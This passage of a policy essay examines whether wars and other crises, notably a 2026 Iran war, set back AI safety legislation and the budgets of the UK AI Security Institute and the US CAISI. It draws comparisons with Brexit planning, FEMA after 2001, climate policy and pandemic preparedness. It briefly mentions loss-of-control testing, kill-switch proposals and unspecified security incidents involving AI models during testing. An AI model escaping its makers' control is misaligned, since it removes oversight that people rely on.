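| Martial law in South Korea, 3 December 2024 | AI Basic Act, awaiting a final vote | Passed on 26 December |
| Iran war, 28 February 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, 31 March 2026 | Took place 44 days late |

Biden's executive order was the most ambitious American measure on AI risk until then. It required companies training the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Two days later, Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

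Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, both flew to Israel in mid-October, so the war took some of their time, but neither was commanding an army in it. Most of the preparation was also complete. The White House had announced in July that it was drafting an order, and Sunak had announced the summit in June. Signing an order takes a president a few minutes, and Biden could send Vice President Kamala Harris to Bletchley in his place. Trump could hardly have sent a deputy to Beijing, because the purpose of that meeting was to bring the two presidents together.

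South Korea's case is more surprising because the crisis was inside the legislature. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, its members voted to demand an end to martial law, and on 14 December they impeached him. On 26 December they passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions, and the next day they impeached the acting president too.

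The near-unanimous vote suggests that the law survived because the parties, though fighting bitterly over the presidency, were not fighting over AI. A committee had also approved the bill in November, before the crisis. The act also promotes the AI industry, and Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cited commentators who called it "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's AI Act. A bill that imposed heavy costs on Korean companies might have needed more negotiation than party leaders had time for that month.

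The pandemic caused only minor disruption to AI policy in Europe. The European Commission published its ideas for regulating AI in February 2020 and asked for comments by May. It extended the deadline by a few weeks during the first lockdowns and received more than 1,200 responses. The extension may have improved the consultation by giving businesses and charities in turmoil a chance to reply. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ten months after the consultation closed, but drafting the world's first broad AI law would have taken a long time even without a pandemic. The G7, a group of large democracies, cancelled its in-person 2020 summit, but as Kraus recounts, its members still joined other countries that year to found the Global Partnership on AI.

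The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva suffered more, though not from a lack of attention, since governments had sent delegations ready to discuss the subject. Russia objected to the agenda and complained that flight bans imposed after the invasion kept its experts from attending. Because the talks operated by consensus, one country could block formal proceedings. Even without the war, a treaty was unlikely, because Russia had long opposed binding rules. The same group of states had already failed to agree to negotiate them at a conference in December 2021, two months before the invasion.

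These cases suggest that measures are most vulnerable when they depend on a leader who is directing a war or need the consent of a country that is fighting one. Measures close to completion seem fairly safe. But this comparison is biased towards finding little harm, because it includes only measures important and advanced enough to have a set date. If a war stopped a president from asking for an AI bill, for example, no missed deadline would be recorded.

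### Why Congress had passed no AI safeguards by autumn 2026

By late September 2026, seven months after the Iran war began, Congress had still not passed a law requiring safeguards for the most advanced AI systems. It had no shortage of proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described several with supporters in both parties:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks that addressed catastrophic risk.
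- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI, including for loss of control.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted the most powerful models to have a "kill switch".

AI was also prominent in Washington that month after recent safety incidents and industry warnings, so members were unlikely to have forgotten about it.

Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies. On social media he called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His opposition matters more than any single legislator's because he can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. House Speaker Mike Johnson, also a Republican, said that companies could regulate themselves. Since the Speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on, a safety bill could fail there without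 reaching the president.

Supporters of legislation also disagreed with one another. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, was working on a separate bipartisan bill and thought federal rules had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

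The influence of lobbying is harder to isolate. On 29 September, Trump and Johnson had lunch with the heads of several AI companies, who signed a voluntary commitment on safety. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson then pointed to the industry's principles and made no commitment to legislation. The companies' promises gave him a reason to wait, but he had already argued for self-regulation two weeks earlier. Some of the loudest warnings about AI had also come from the industry, so its leaders were not all pressing for the same thing.

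The approaching midterm elections left little time for debate. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said he did not expect a vote and mentioned the tight schedule and other priorities. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, suggested returning to AI in the "lame-duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. The tight schedule can explain why nothing passed in September, but nothing had passed in the spring either, when the election was further off.

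A war could have added to these obstacles by taking up debate time and making party leaders less willing to spend effort on other issues. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on the same bill as Cruz but wondered whether it would make progress "with everything going on right now". He may have meant the war, the elections or both.

An episode on the day of the White House lunch suggests that time was not the main constraint. Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI safety board by unanimous consent, a procedure that takes minutes but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department and that Congress should not act hastily. Warner can hardly have expected to pass a contested bill that did not yet have a number, so the request was partly a way to draw attention to the issue.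 Still, Cruz's stated objections would have applied equally in peacetime.

The longer record is also evidence against the war as the main cause. Congress considered AI legislation in 2023 and 2024 without passing comprehensive safeguards, and in 2025, as Kraus noted, it considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them. Without the Iran war, Trump and Johnson would still have opposed new rules, and the bills' supporters would still have disagreed about state laws. If Trump had instead demanded a safety law, Congress could plausibly have passed one during the war. Presidential opposition and disagreement over what the bills should say explain much more of the inaction than the war does. The calendar mainly affected when Congress could vote, and lobbying probably strengthened existing opposition.

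### The earlier retreat from AI safety

Governments outside the United States had also lost interest in AI safety before the Iran war. Kraus compared the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which asked developers to test for dangers such as self-replicating models, with its June 2025 statement on AI, which did not contain the word "safety" and dealt almost entirely with economic benefits.

Other institutions moved in the same direction. An international summit in Paris in February 2025 focused on investment rather than on danger, as the Bletchley summit had. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

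The timing of this retreat suggests that wars are not the main reason governments neglect AI risk. Official interest in AI safety peaked in 2023 and 2024, during major wars in Ukraine and, from October 2023, in Gaza, and declined in 2025. A crisis did interrupt the G7 meeting in June 2025, when Trump left a day early because of fighting between Israel and Iran, but governments had already changed their tone in Paris four months before.

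Kraus attributes the retreat mainly to the Trump administration, competition with China, pressure from industry and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. The change of US president cannot be the whole explanation, because France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election. At that time, the French company Mistral was becoming a national champion.

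In this account, war appears as a reason to want more AI. Ukraine's use of AI in drone warfare showed governments its military value. In 2025 NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted that some risks in buying them were unavoidable.

### How war moves Congress towards the president

A war may also affect AI bills by changing how legislators vote. In *The Wartime President* (2013), the political scientists William Howell, Saul Jackman and Jon Rogowski studied whether Congress defers more to presidents in wartime. They examined how members voted and how closely the budgets they passed matched the president's requests. During the Second World War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved markedly towards the president's position on domestic as well as military matters. The shift was much smaller during the Vietnam War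 and the 1991 Gulf War.

Their explanation is that legislators judge a policy by its consequences for the whole country and for their own district. A major war makes the national consequences seem more important. Presidents usually know more about these consequences than legislators do, so legislators have more reason to follow the president. Wars that dominate national politics less leave legislators freer to put their districts first.

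A war could help pass strict AI rules if the president wanted them, but under Trump it should make safeguards less likely, even if every member of Congress still follows AI closely. Members might give less weight to local complaints about data centres or to their own states' AI laws, and more to the president's argument that regulation would help China.

The Iran war probably had a weaker effect than the Second World War. In March, Hass's colleague Pattie Kim called the Iran war "extremely unpopular" among Americans, and an unpopular war gives legislators little reason to stand with the president. Several Republicans openly disagreed with the president on AI in September. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the claim that the danger is a hoax, and Hawley called for mandatory tests before companies release advanced models. There have also been too few major wars to estimate the effect precisely,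 and the largest recent shift followed a direct attack on American soil, which may have mattered more than the fighting that followed.

A better test would compare votes on the same AI question before and during the war. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. If senators who opposed that moratorium voted for a nearly identical one during the war, deference to a wartime president would be one possible reason. Researchers would still have to distinguish it from party and industry pressure, for example by checking whether the same senators had also moved towards Trump on subjects unrelated to AI.

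## What crises do to staff and budgets

The officials who test AI models and draft guidance may spend a war working on something else, even if the legislature's views on AI do not change. Managers can reassign staff within days, often without asking anyone outside the department. Money usually moves more slowly because a finance ministry or a legislature has to approve the transfer. A government can also refuse new money it would have granted in a quieter year, which is harder to notice because the budget stays the same.

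Staff and budget losses can last longer than the crisis. If a ministry borrows five members of a ten-person AI testing team for six months, the team loses 30 person-months of work. If two of the five then take other jobs, and each replacement takes a year to hire and train, the team loses up to 24 more. The people who leave also take their contacts at AI companies and their memory of which tests failed. Budgets recover slowly too, because officials usually start from this year's figure when they negotiate next year's.

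### Brexit planning and Britain's pandemic preparations

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise produced 22 lessons, and a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had until 2018 to act on them. Meanwhile, Britain was negotiating its departure from the European Union, and officials were also preparing, in Operation Yellowhammer, to leave without an agreement. Brexit had a set date, though politicians repeatedly moved it, while the next pandemic might have been decades away.

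According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the board heard in November 2018 that planning for a no-deal Brexit had grown and would keep growing. The chair reminded members that prioritising one area should not mean neglecting others. Two months later, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that coordinated emergency planning, continued "a small number of essential activities" and paused all other work unrelated to a no-deal exit.

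The board did not meet in the year to November 2019, according to Reed's *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*. In the health department, almost 20 strands of pandemic work slowed, paused or stopped, including plans to prepare care homes. Two expert witnesses, Bruce Mann and David Alexander, told the inquiry that no-deal planning had delayed or paused a "significant majority" of the pandemic work begun in 2017, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023).

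The disruption spread beyond London. Northern Ireland paused its work on hospital and social care capacity throughout 2019 and had not resumed it when COVID-19 appeared. Scotland's pandemic board held no meetings between November 2018 and June 2019, because officials were unavailable or working on Yellowhammer. In Wales, officials seem to have waited for the London board to update the national pandemic strategy before doing their own work, even though their office still had staff.

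In June 2020, 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons remained incomplete across the UK. Yellowhammer cannot explain all of them. The programme was already two years late, and the inquiry concluded that it would have missed its deadline "whether Operation Yellowhammer intervened or not". The pandemic had also been occupying the same officials for months by then. Scotland had only eight lessons outstanding when the pandemic struck, despite its cancelled meetings. The inquiry also blamed bureaucracy, poor institutional memory and too little outside scrutiny. Northern Ireland's emergency planning branch had lacked money for years, and an internal email of November 2019 called the branch "not fit for purpose".

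Finishing the list would not have fixed everything, because British plans assumed a pandemic would make large numbers of people ill and said little about how to stop it spreading. Still, the inquiry judged that the country would have been far better prepared if governments had acted on the lessons of Cygnus and earlier exercises.

Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, defended the preparations for a no-deal Brexit. He told the inquiry that they had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could then redeploy. Michael Gove, another minister, agreed. Officials had also learned how essential supply chains worked, built closer relationships with industry and increased their stocks of critical medicines.

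These benefits matter for AI too, since a government that hires cyber-security experts for a war may later use them to test AI models. But extra staff could not produce in a few weeks the care home plans that specialists had stopped writing a year earlier. The inquiry accepted that Yellowhammer had brought some benefits but found that the system relied on stopping work on one potential emergency to concentrate on another. Government often shifted work this way, and not only for Brexit. A senior Cabinet Office official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced his department to change its priorities, or more than two a year.

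With Yellowhammer, the possibility of a crisis was enough to move people away from a slower risk. The emergency never came, because Britain left the EU with an agreement on 31 January 2020.

### American disaster planning after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed US government staffing and budgets. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to disasters such as hurricanes and floods, lost its independence in 2003 when it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,300 people. Investigators then asked whether preparing for terrorists had left the country less ready for storms.

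In the 2005 financial year, almost three-quarters of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) grant money for state and local emergency preparedness went to programmes focused on terrorism, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006). The main grant for emergencies of every kind received 5%. Another DHS office took over that grant from FEMA the same year, so FEMA lost much of its influence over how states trained and planned.

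The rules attached to the money could also be strict. The department refused New Orleans's request to buy inexpensive aluminium boats for its police and firefighters to use in flood rescues, according to the city's head of homeland security. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House of Representatives committee report, includes this account and one from Alabama officials, who said that federal rules made them build almost all of their roughly 50 exercises a year around a terrorist threat, although they considered natural disasters much more likely.

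Much of the counterterrorism money paid for things that were also useful in a storm. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in July 2005 that states could use the grants for other hazards. Thirty of the 36 capabilities that emergency workers needed applied to both terrorist attacks and other disasters. In 2004, the department's grants paid for more than $1 billion of equipment useful for both, mostly radios and other communications systems.

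Between 2000 and 2005, the main all-hazards grant, which funded general preparedness, grew by about 45% in Louisiana and Alabama and by 50% in Mississippi, before adjusting for inflation. It grew even though terrorism took most preparedness spending, much as the number of AI stories can rise in a week dominated by other news. State officials said the grant mainly covered salaries and overheads, leaving little for catastrophe planning.

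The loss of people did more obvious damage. When Katrina struck, about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting directors. The heads of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions had all left since 2003. FEMA had once trained a national response team of about 125 hand-picked people. After 2002 the funding for such teams ran out, training exercises stopped, and the teams became little more than names on a roster. FEMA's senior field officers warned its director about this in June 2004, apparently without result.

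Terrorism was not the only cause. FEMA had been loosening its control over state grants since 1996, many experienced employees were reaching retirement age, and the agency had reorganised more than five times in a decade. Its director, Michael Brown, said that joining the new department had cost FEMA almost 15% of its operating budget, but the department's finance chief replied that most of the money had gone with functions transferred elsewhere. Katrina would have strained any agency, but the House committee concluded that the problems with staffing, training and organisation had made an inadequate response to a storm of that size "all but inevitable".

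The damage took years to become visible because old preparations kept working. In April 2005 Dave Liebersbach, who led an association of state emergency managers, told Congress that the successful response to the previous year's hurricanes had depended on earlier programmes. He expected the country to fail to handle a similar disaster in five years if nothing changed, but Hurricane Katrina struck four months later. An AI safety team could likewise seem effective for some time after losing its best people, because the tests they built would keep working until new models made them obsolete.

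Katrina led Congress to reorganise FEMA again, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* describes, but FEMA hardly changed how it allocated its grants. Fortune (2020) reported that about 75% of its preparedness grants still went to programmes with links to counter-terrorism in 2019, the year after two hurricanes did more than $50 billion of damage. The grant categories may not match those of 2005 exactly, but FEMA was evidently still following the priorities of 2001 18 years later.

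### A British trade between aid and defence

Governments seldom say which programme they cut to pay for another, but the British government did so on 25 February 2025. Citing Russia's war in Ukraine and the threat to European security, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to raise defence spending from about 2.3% of national output to 2.5% by 2027. He said he would pay for it by cutting foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. Each change amounted to roughly £6 billion a year.

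The war created the demand for more defence spending, but Starmer chose to fund it by cutting aid. Anneliese Dodds, the minister responsible for aid, supported the increase but resigned over that choice. She had wanted the government to consider its borrowing rules and taxes as well. Aid was a convenient target because it was large and most of its beneficiaries could not vote in Britain. People whom a future AI system might harm are also poorly placed to lobby, because nobody knows who they are.

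The UK government had already cut the aid budget in 2021, from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income, because of the cost of the pandemic. It called that cut temporary, but aid was still at 0.5% when Starmer cut it again.

### What AI safety bodies have to lose

The government bodies that test advanced AI have budgets far too small to finance a war. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, grew out of a taskforce that the government created in 2023 with £100 million. Its whole current budget of £60 million a year would have covered 1% of Starmer's increase in defence spending. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. CAISI's budget is about $11 million, roughly the price of five or six Tomahawk cruise missiles.

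| Body and period | Budget | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | Before the Iran war |
| AI Security Institute, each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | Planned before the war |
| AI Security Institute, addition announced in October 2026 | £120 million in total | During the war |
| CAISI, before the requested increase | $11 million | Set before the war |
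| CAISI, request for 2027 | $28 million | Largely prepared before the war |

The planned British reduction is unrelated to Iran. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the institute's four-year total of £240 million after the government's June 2025 spending review, and DSIT (2025), the science ministry, published the annual figures that October. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26.

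The decline reflected a choice about priorities rather than general austerity. The ministry's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation, and funding for ARIA, an agency that backs ambitious and risky research, was due to more than double. The ministry said that the institute's allocation was meant to maintain its current operations, but a stable budget pays for less testing if each new model costs more to test than the last.

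In October 2026, nearly eight months after the Iran war began, the British government promised the institute another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the decision to growing concern about cyber-attacks and to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. If the government spreads the money evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, the institute's annual budget will rise by two-thirds, to £100 million. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats.

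This is strong evidence that a war does not necessarily block new money for AI safety, though the sum might have been larger in peacetime. The money might also have been harder to refuse because it was not requested for safety alone. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) advertised a package that would spread the benefits of AI and help British AI companies grow, as well as protect the country.

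### American budgets, a shutdown and a war

CAISI was short of money before the war. On 14 January 2026, six weeks before the fighting began, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), about nine times its budget at the time.

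The administration then asked Congress for $28 million for CAISI in the 2027 financial year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026). This would be an increase for CAISI, even though the same request would reduce NIST's budget to $854 million, a 28% cut if projects added by individual members of Congress are excluded. Most of the cut would come from closing a programme that helps small manufacturers and from shrinking NIST's laboratories. A House bill would save the manufacturing programme but give the laboratories slightly less than the administration requested, so CAISI might gain money while colleagues whose expertise it uses lose funding.

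The administration had also tried to cut NIST before the war. For 2026, it requested a reduction of $325 million and accused the agency of having funded teaching materials that advanced "a radical climate agenda", according to MeriTalk. A House panel rejected the cut and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million instead. The war therefore may not explain NIST's losses in the 2027 request.

The budget request for 2027 is weak evidence about the war's effects because officials had probably settled much of it before the war began. It is also only a request, and Congress decides what CAISI receives. If the war does reduce funding for civilian science, the effect is more likely to appear in the request for 2028, which the White House will send to Congress in 2027.

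The American government shutdown of 2025 shows how a political emergency can reduce staff time without reducing budgets. From 1 October to 12 November, Congress and the president could not agree on a budget, mainly because they disagreed about health insurance subsidies. Agencies without funding, including NIST, had to send home employees whose work the law did not exempt, though these employees were paid later. A team that stopped work for all 43 days would have lost about 12% of its year, but its annual accounts might look normal.

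The effects of such a dispute can continue after staff return to work. Until NIST received its full budget in January 2026, it operated on temporary funding, under which agencies generally cannot start new programmes. Any expansion of CAISI therefore had to wait until nearly four months into the financial year. The delay was not a lasting loss, and the administration later sought a much larger budget. But even short delays can matter to a body that tests new AI models, because it may have only a few weeks between receiving a model and the model's public release.

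### Why people and political support matter more than money

So far, neither the shutdown nor the Iran war has visibly cut the budget of either body. Both cost so little that a government that wants to keep them can nearly always afford to, even during a war. A serious cut would therefore suggest that they had lost political support, whatever reason ministers gave.

Staff are harder to protect. The British institute had about 30 technical employees in the spring of 2024 and more than 100 by late 2025, and AI companies can offer many of them several times a civil servant's salary. CAISI is smaller. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, its $11 million budget would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing. Losing five specialists to a war effort would take away more than a tenth of its staff. Experts in AI-enabled hacking would be the most likely to leave, because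 military and intelligence agencies also want them.

There is no public evidence that either government has moved its AI testers to work on the Iran war. But FEMA's decline and the cancelled meetings in Scotland became widely known only because disasters led to official inquiries, so this lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

The largest known disruption to the American body came from a policy change. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and in June the administration gave it its present name and a new mission. According to Gates and Szakal, the extra money for 2027 would help speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad. It would also pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for studies of Chinese models. Some of this work addresses AI risk, but the stated plans do not mention AI that escapes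 its makers' control, so work on that danger could shrink even if the budget more than doubles.

In Britain, support has been steadier. The AI Security Institute began under Rishi Sunak and has outlasted both his premiership and Starmer's. By November, when its directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the country had a new leader. The institute's purpose remains unsettled despite its funding. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading "a delicate path" between staying close to the countries that build the most powerful AI and answering louder calls for regulation.

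Both bodies also depend on ministers' goodwill to survive. The British institute is part of the science ministry, and Congress has not yet passed the law that Obernolte proposed to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. In a crisis, a government could merge either body into a larger security agency, as happened to FEMA when it became part of the Department of Homeland Security. FEMA's merger needed a law, but merging either of these bodies would not require a vote. Legal status would make such a change slower and more public, but it would not guarantee money. Britain's target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid had been law since 2015 when Starmer cut aid to less than half that level.

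## How climate, pandemic and arms control policy fared after crises

Britain put defence spending ahead of its aid target even though the target was law, but other long-term policies have survived crises unchanged or even become stronger. Climate policy has the most useful record because governments had announced their plans before each of the four global shocks that have hit it since 2008. Those plans can be compared with what governments then passed, delayed or dropped.

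Emissions alone are a poor guide to how climate policy fared after a crisis. Global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 1% in 2009 and about 5% in 2020 because factories closed and people travelled less. Both times, emissions rebounded the following year.

### The 2008 crash and the American climate bill

On 26 June 2009, nine months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the US House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies buy and sell them. The bill aimed to cut American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. The Senate never voted on it, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up trying to pass it on 22 July 2010.

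The recession probably reduced support for the climate bill. Unemployment had reached 10% in October 2009, and opponents called the bill a tax on energy. But Congress still had time to pass major laws. President Barack Obama signed a health insurance law in March 2010 and the Dodd-Frank Act, a huge reform of banking rules, the day before Reid gave up on the climate bill. Party leaders had put both ahead of the climate bill, and only the banking law was a response to the crash.

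The bill might well have failed even in a healthy economy. In June 2008, three months before Lehman collapsed, a similar bill had won only 48 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance. Several Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were reluctant to support any such limit, and in January 2010 the party lost its sixtieth seat.

The recession made it harder to limit emissions, but it sped up spending on clean energy. The stimulus law of February 2009 included about $90 billion for clean energy, because Congress wanted projects that would create jobs quickly.

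The Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 was supposed to produce a binding treaty, but it ended with a short accord that let countries choose their own targets, and the full conference did not adopt it. Rich and developing countries had disagreed for years about who should have to cut emissions, so the 2008 financial crash was not the main obstacle. The crash may have contributed indirectly by making the Senate less willing to pass climate legislation, which limited what Obama could credibly promise. Governments did not reach a broad agreement until Paris in 2015, and that agreement also let each country set its own target.

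### European climate policy through a pandemic and a war

In December 2019 the European Union (EU) announced its Green Deal, a programme to stop adding to global warming by 2050. Three months later the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, said Europe should forget about it and concentrate on the coronavirus. But in July 2020 EU leaders agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund, and to draw on its main part, governments had to devote at least 37% of their spending plans to climate measures.

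The timing of the Green Deal helped, because officials needed to spend a great deal of money quickly and already had a list of things to spend it on. The EU would probably have passed its climate law without the pandemic, but it would hardly have borrowed on this scale. However, the European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that the reported climate share overstated actual climate spending by at least €34.5 billion. The pandemic also delayed the next UN climate summit by a year, to November 2021.

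Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Europe a military reason to use less gas. That May, the European Commission published REPowerEU, a plan to end the EU's dependence on Russian fossil fuels. The resulting law raised the EU's 2030 target for renewable energy from 32% of consumption to 42.5%. The Commission had already proposed 40% in July 2021, seven months before the invasion, so the war can account for only about a quarter of the increase. The war also led governments to approve wind and solar projects faster.

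Several countries burned more coal during the gas shortage, and Russia was not the only reason. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also points to weak hydropower and widespread breakdowns at French nuclear plants. The effect on plant closures lasted well beyond the emergency. Carbon Brief (2025) reported that EU coal plant retirements stalled for two years after the shortage. *New coal plants hit ‘10-year’ global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that even in 2025, 69% of planned retirements did not happen.

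Governments in the EU kept old coal plants available past their planned closure dates in case gas ran short again, but used them less and less as wind and solar power grew. Coal-fired generation is now more than 40% below its 2022 level. Counting missed closure dates would therefore exaggerate the harm to climate policy, much as counting delayed AI bills might exaggerate the harm to AI policy if regulators could achieve the same things with powers they already had.

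### Asia's renewed use of coal in 2026

The Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz, which temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas supply, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). Gas prices rose, and power companies in Asia and Europe switched to coal where they could.

By the end of March 2026, South Korea had lifted its caps on electricity from coal, Indonesia was reserving more of its coal for use at home, and Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam were running coal plants harder, according to press reports collected by the Media and Climate Change Observatory. *IEA's Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), from the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal, describes how Japan temporarily relaxed its restrictions on inefficient coal plants. Lempriere counted at least eight countries that announced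 plans to burn more coal, or to review their move away from it, in the first month of the war.

Before the war, forecasters expected world coal demand to fall slightly in 2026. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts a 1.2% rise, to a record 8.94 billion tonnes. The war is a major cause, but not the only one.

| | Expected change in coal demand, 2026 | Causes other than the war |
|---|---|---|
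| World | +1.2% | Strong El Niño, a weather pattern that raised demand for cooling and reduced hydropower |
| India | +4.2% | Return to normal growth after an unusually wet 2025 |
| China | +1% | Strong electricity demand and weak wind |
| South Korea | +6% | Low output from nuclear plants |
| Japan | −1% | Weaker industry |
| United States | −7% | Cheap domestic gas and more renewable power |

India and China together add about 100 million tonnes, as much as the net increase worldwide, but most of India's growth would have happened anyway. South Korea, which changed its rules most visibly, adds only about 7 million. Its coal-fired generation rose by 30% in the first quarter, but the war was under way for only the last month, so a shortfall in nuclear power must explain a good part of the rise.

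Many of the policy changes were also brief. South Korea postponed the closure of one coal plant, due in June, by nine months and was reviewing two more, according to Fortune (2026), while its president called for a faster move to renewable energy. The IEA expects world coal demand to fall by 0.4% in 2027 if tensions ease. Longer-lasting damage is more likely in Southeast Asia, because new coal plants can run for decades after the war. *Iran war turns Asia toward diversifying energy supplies, undermining climate goals* (Delgado, 2026) reported that governments there were investing in coal as a buffer against future crises, even as they explored nuclear power and promised more renewables.

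The war also strengthened the case for clean energy, but it has not yet visibly sped up the growth of solar power. Solar generation should grow by about 600 terawatt hours in 2026, roughly what it added in 2025. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article about the agency's annual outlook, that many governments now treat electrification as a way to protect their energy supplies. But the agency's main scenarios changed little from the year before, and November's UN climate summit in Turkey failed to adopt a global electrification goal.

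Emissions from fossil fuels and cement will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, led by a 1.9% drop in emissions from oil, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. Estimates range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The IEA expects power sector emissions to rise by 1%. Oil use fell because of high prices rather than climate policy, and the drop may not outlast the war.

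None of the four shocks ended climate policy. Mostly, they delayed rules that imposed visible costs, and they released money for projects that also met immediate needs.

### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

Official figures put deaths from COVID-19 at more than 7 million, and estimates of the full toll are several times higher. Yet governments began to lose interest in pandemic preparedness within about two years. This suggests that crises from other fields are not the main threat to long-term policy, since interest can fade even after a crisis in the same field.

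The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. A new Pandemic Fund at the World Bank raised about $2 billion in its first two years, roughly a tenth of that rate. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion pandemic preparedness programme in September 2021, when thousands of Americans were dying of Covid-19 every week, but Congress never provided most of the money.

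In February 2024 EU leaders agreed on €50 billion of aid for Ukraine and funded part of it from existing programmes. They took €1 billion from EU4Health, a €5.3 billion programme set up in response to the pandemic. This is about as clear a case as can be found in a budget of a new crisis crowding out spending on an earlier one, though the cut was less than a fifth of the programme's funding.

The largest cuts had more to do with politics than with distraction. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, which he blamed for mishandling the pandemic. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion. That August, the American health department ended 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines using mRNA, the technology behind the most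 successful COVID-19 vaccines. The people who made these decisions remembered the pandemic well and were angry about how governments and scientists had handled it.

Diplomacy was slow too. WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted a text in May 2025, without the United States. They left the most disputed part, on how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex, and no country could sign the agreement until they had adopted the annex. In a study of what past crises imply for AI governance, the think tank Chatham House argues that critical parts of the agreement, including those on fair access to vaccines and lasting funding, are missing or not binding.

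Chatham House attributes the weak outcome to disputes over the origin of the virus, public distrust of experts, and a WHO that already had little power. Governments could blame one another instead of admitting that they were all vulnerable. On this account, more attention would not have helped much, because people were already paying attention but drew opposite conclusions.

Some gains have lasted. In 2024 WHO members amended the International Health Regulations, an existing set of binding rules, to create a new level of alert for pandemics, and the changes have bound most countries since September 2025. The EU still has the health emergency authority it founded in 2021. As Downs would have expected, more institutions deal with pandemics now than before COVID-19, though far fewer than governments talked about in 2020.

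### Arms control after Cuba and after Ukraine

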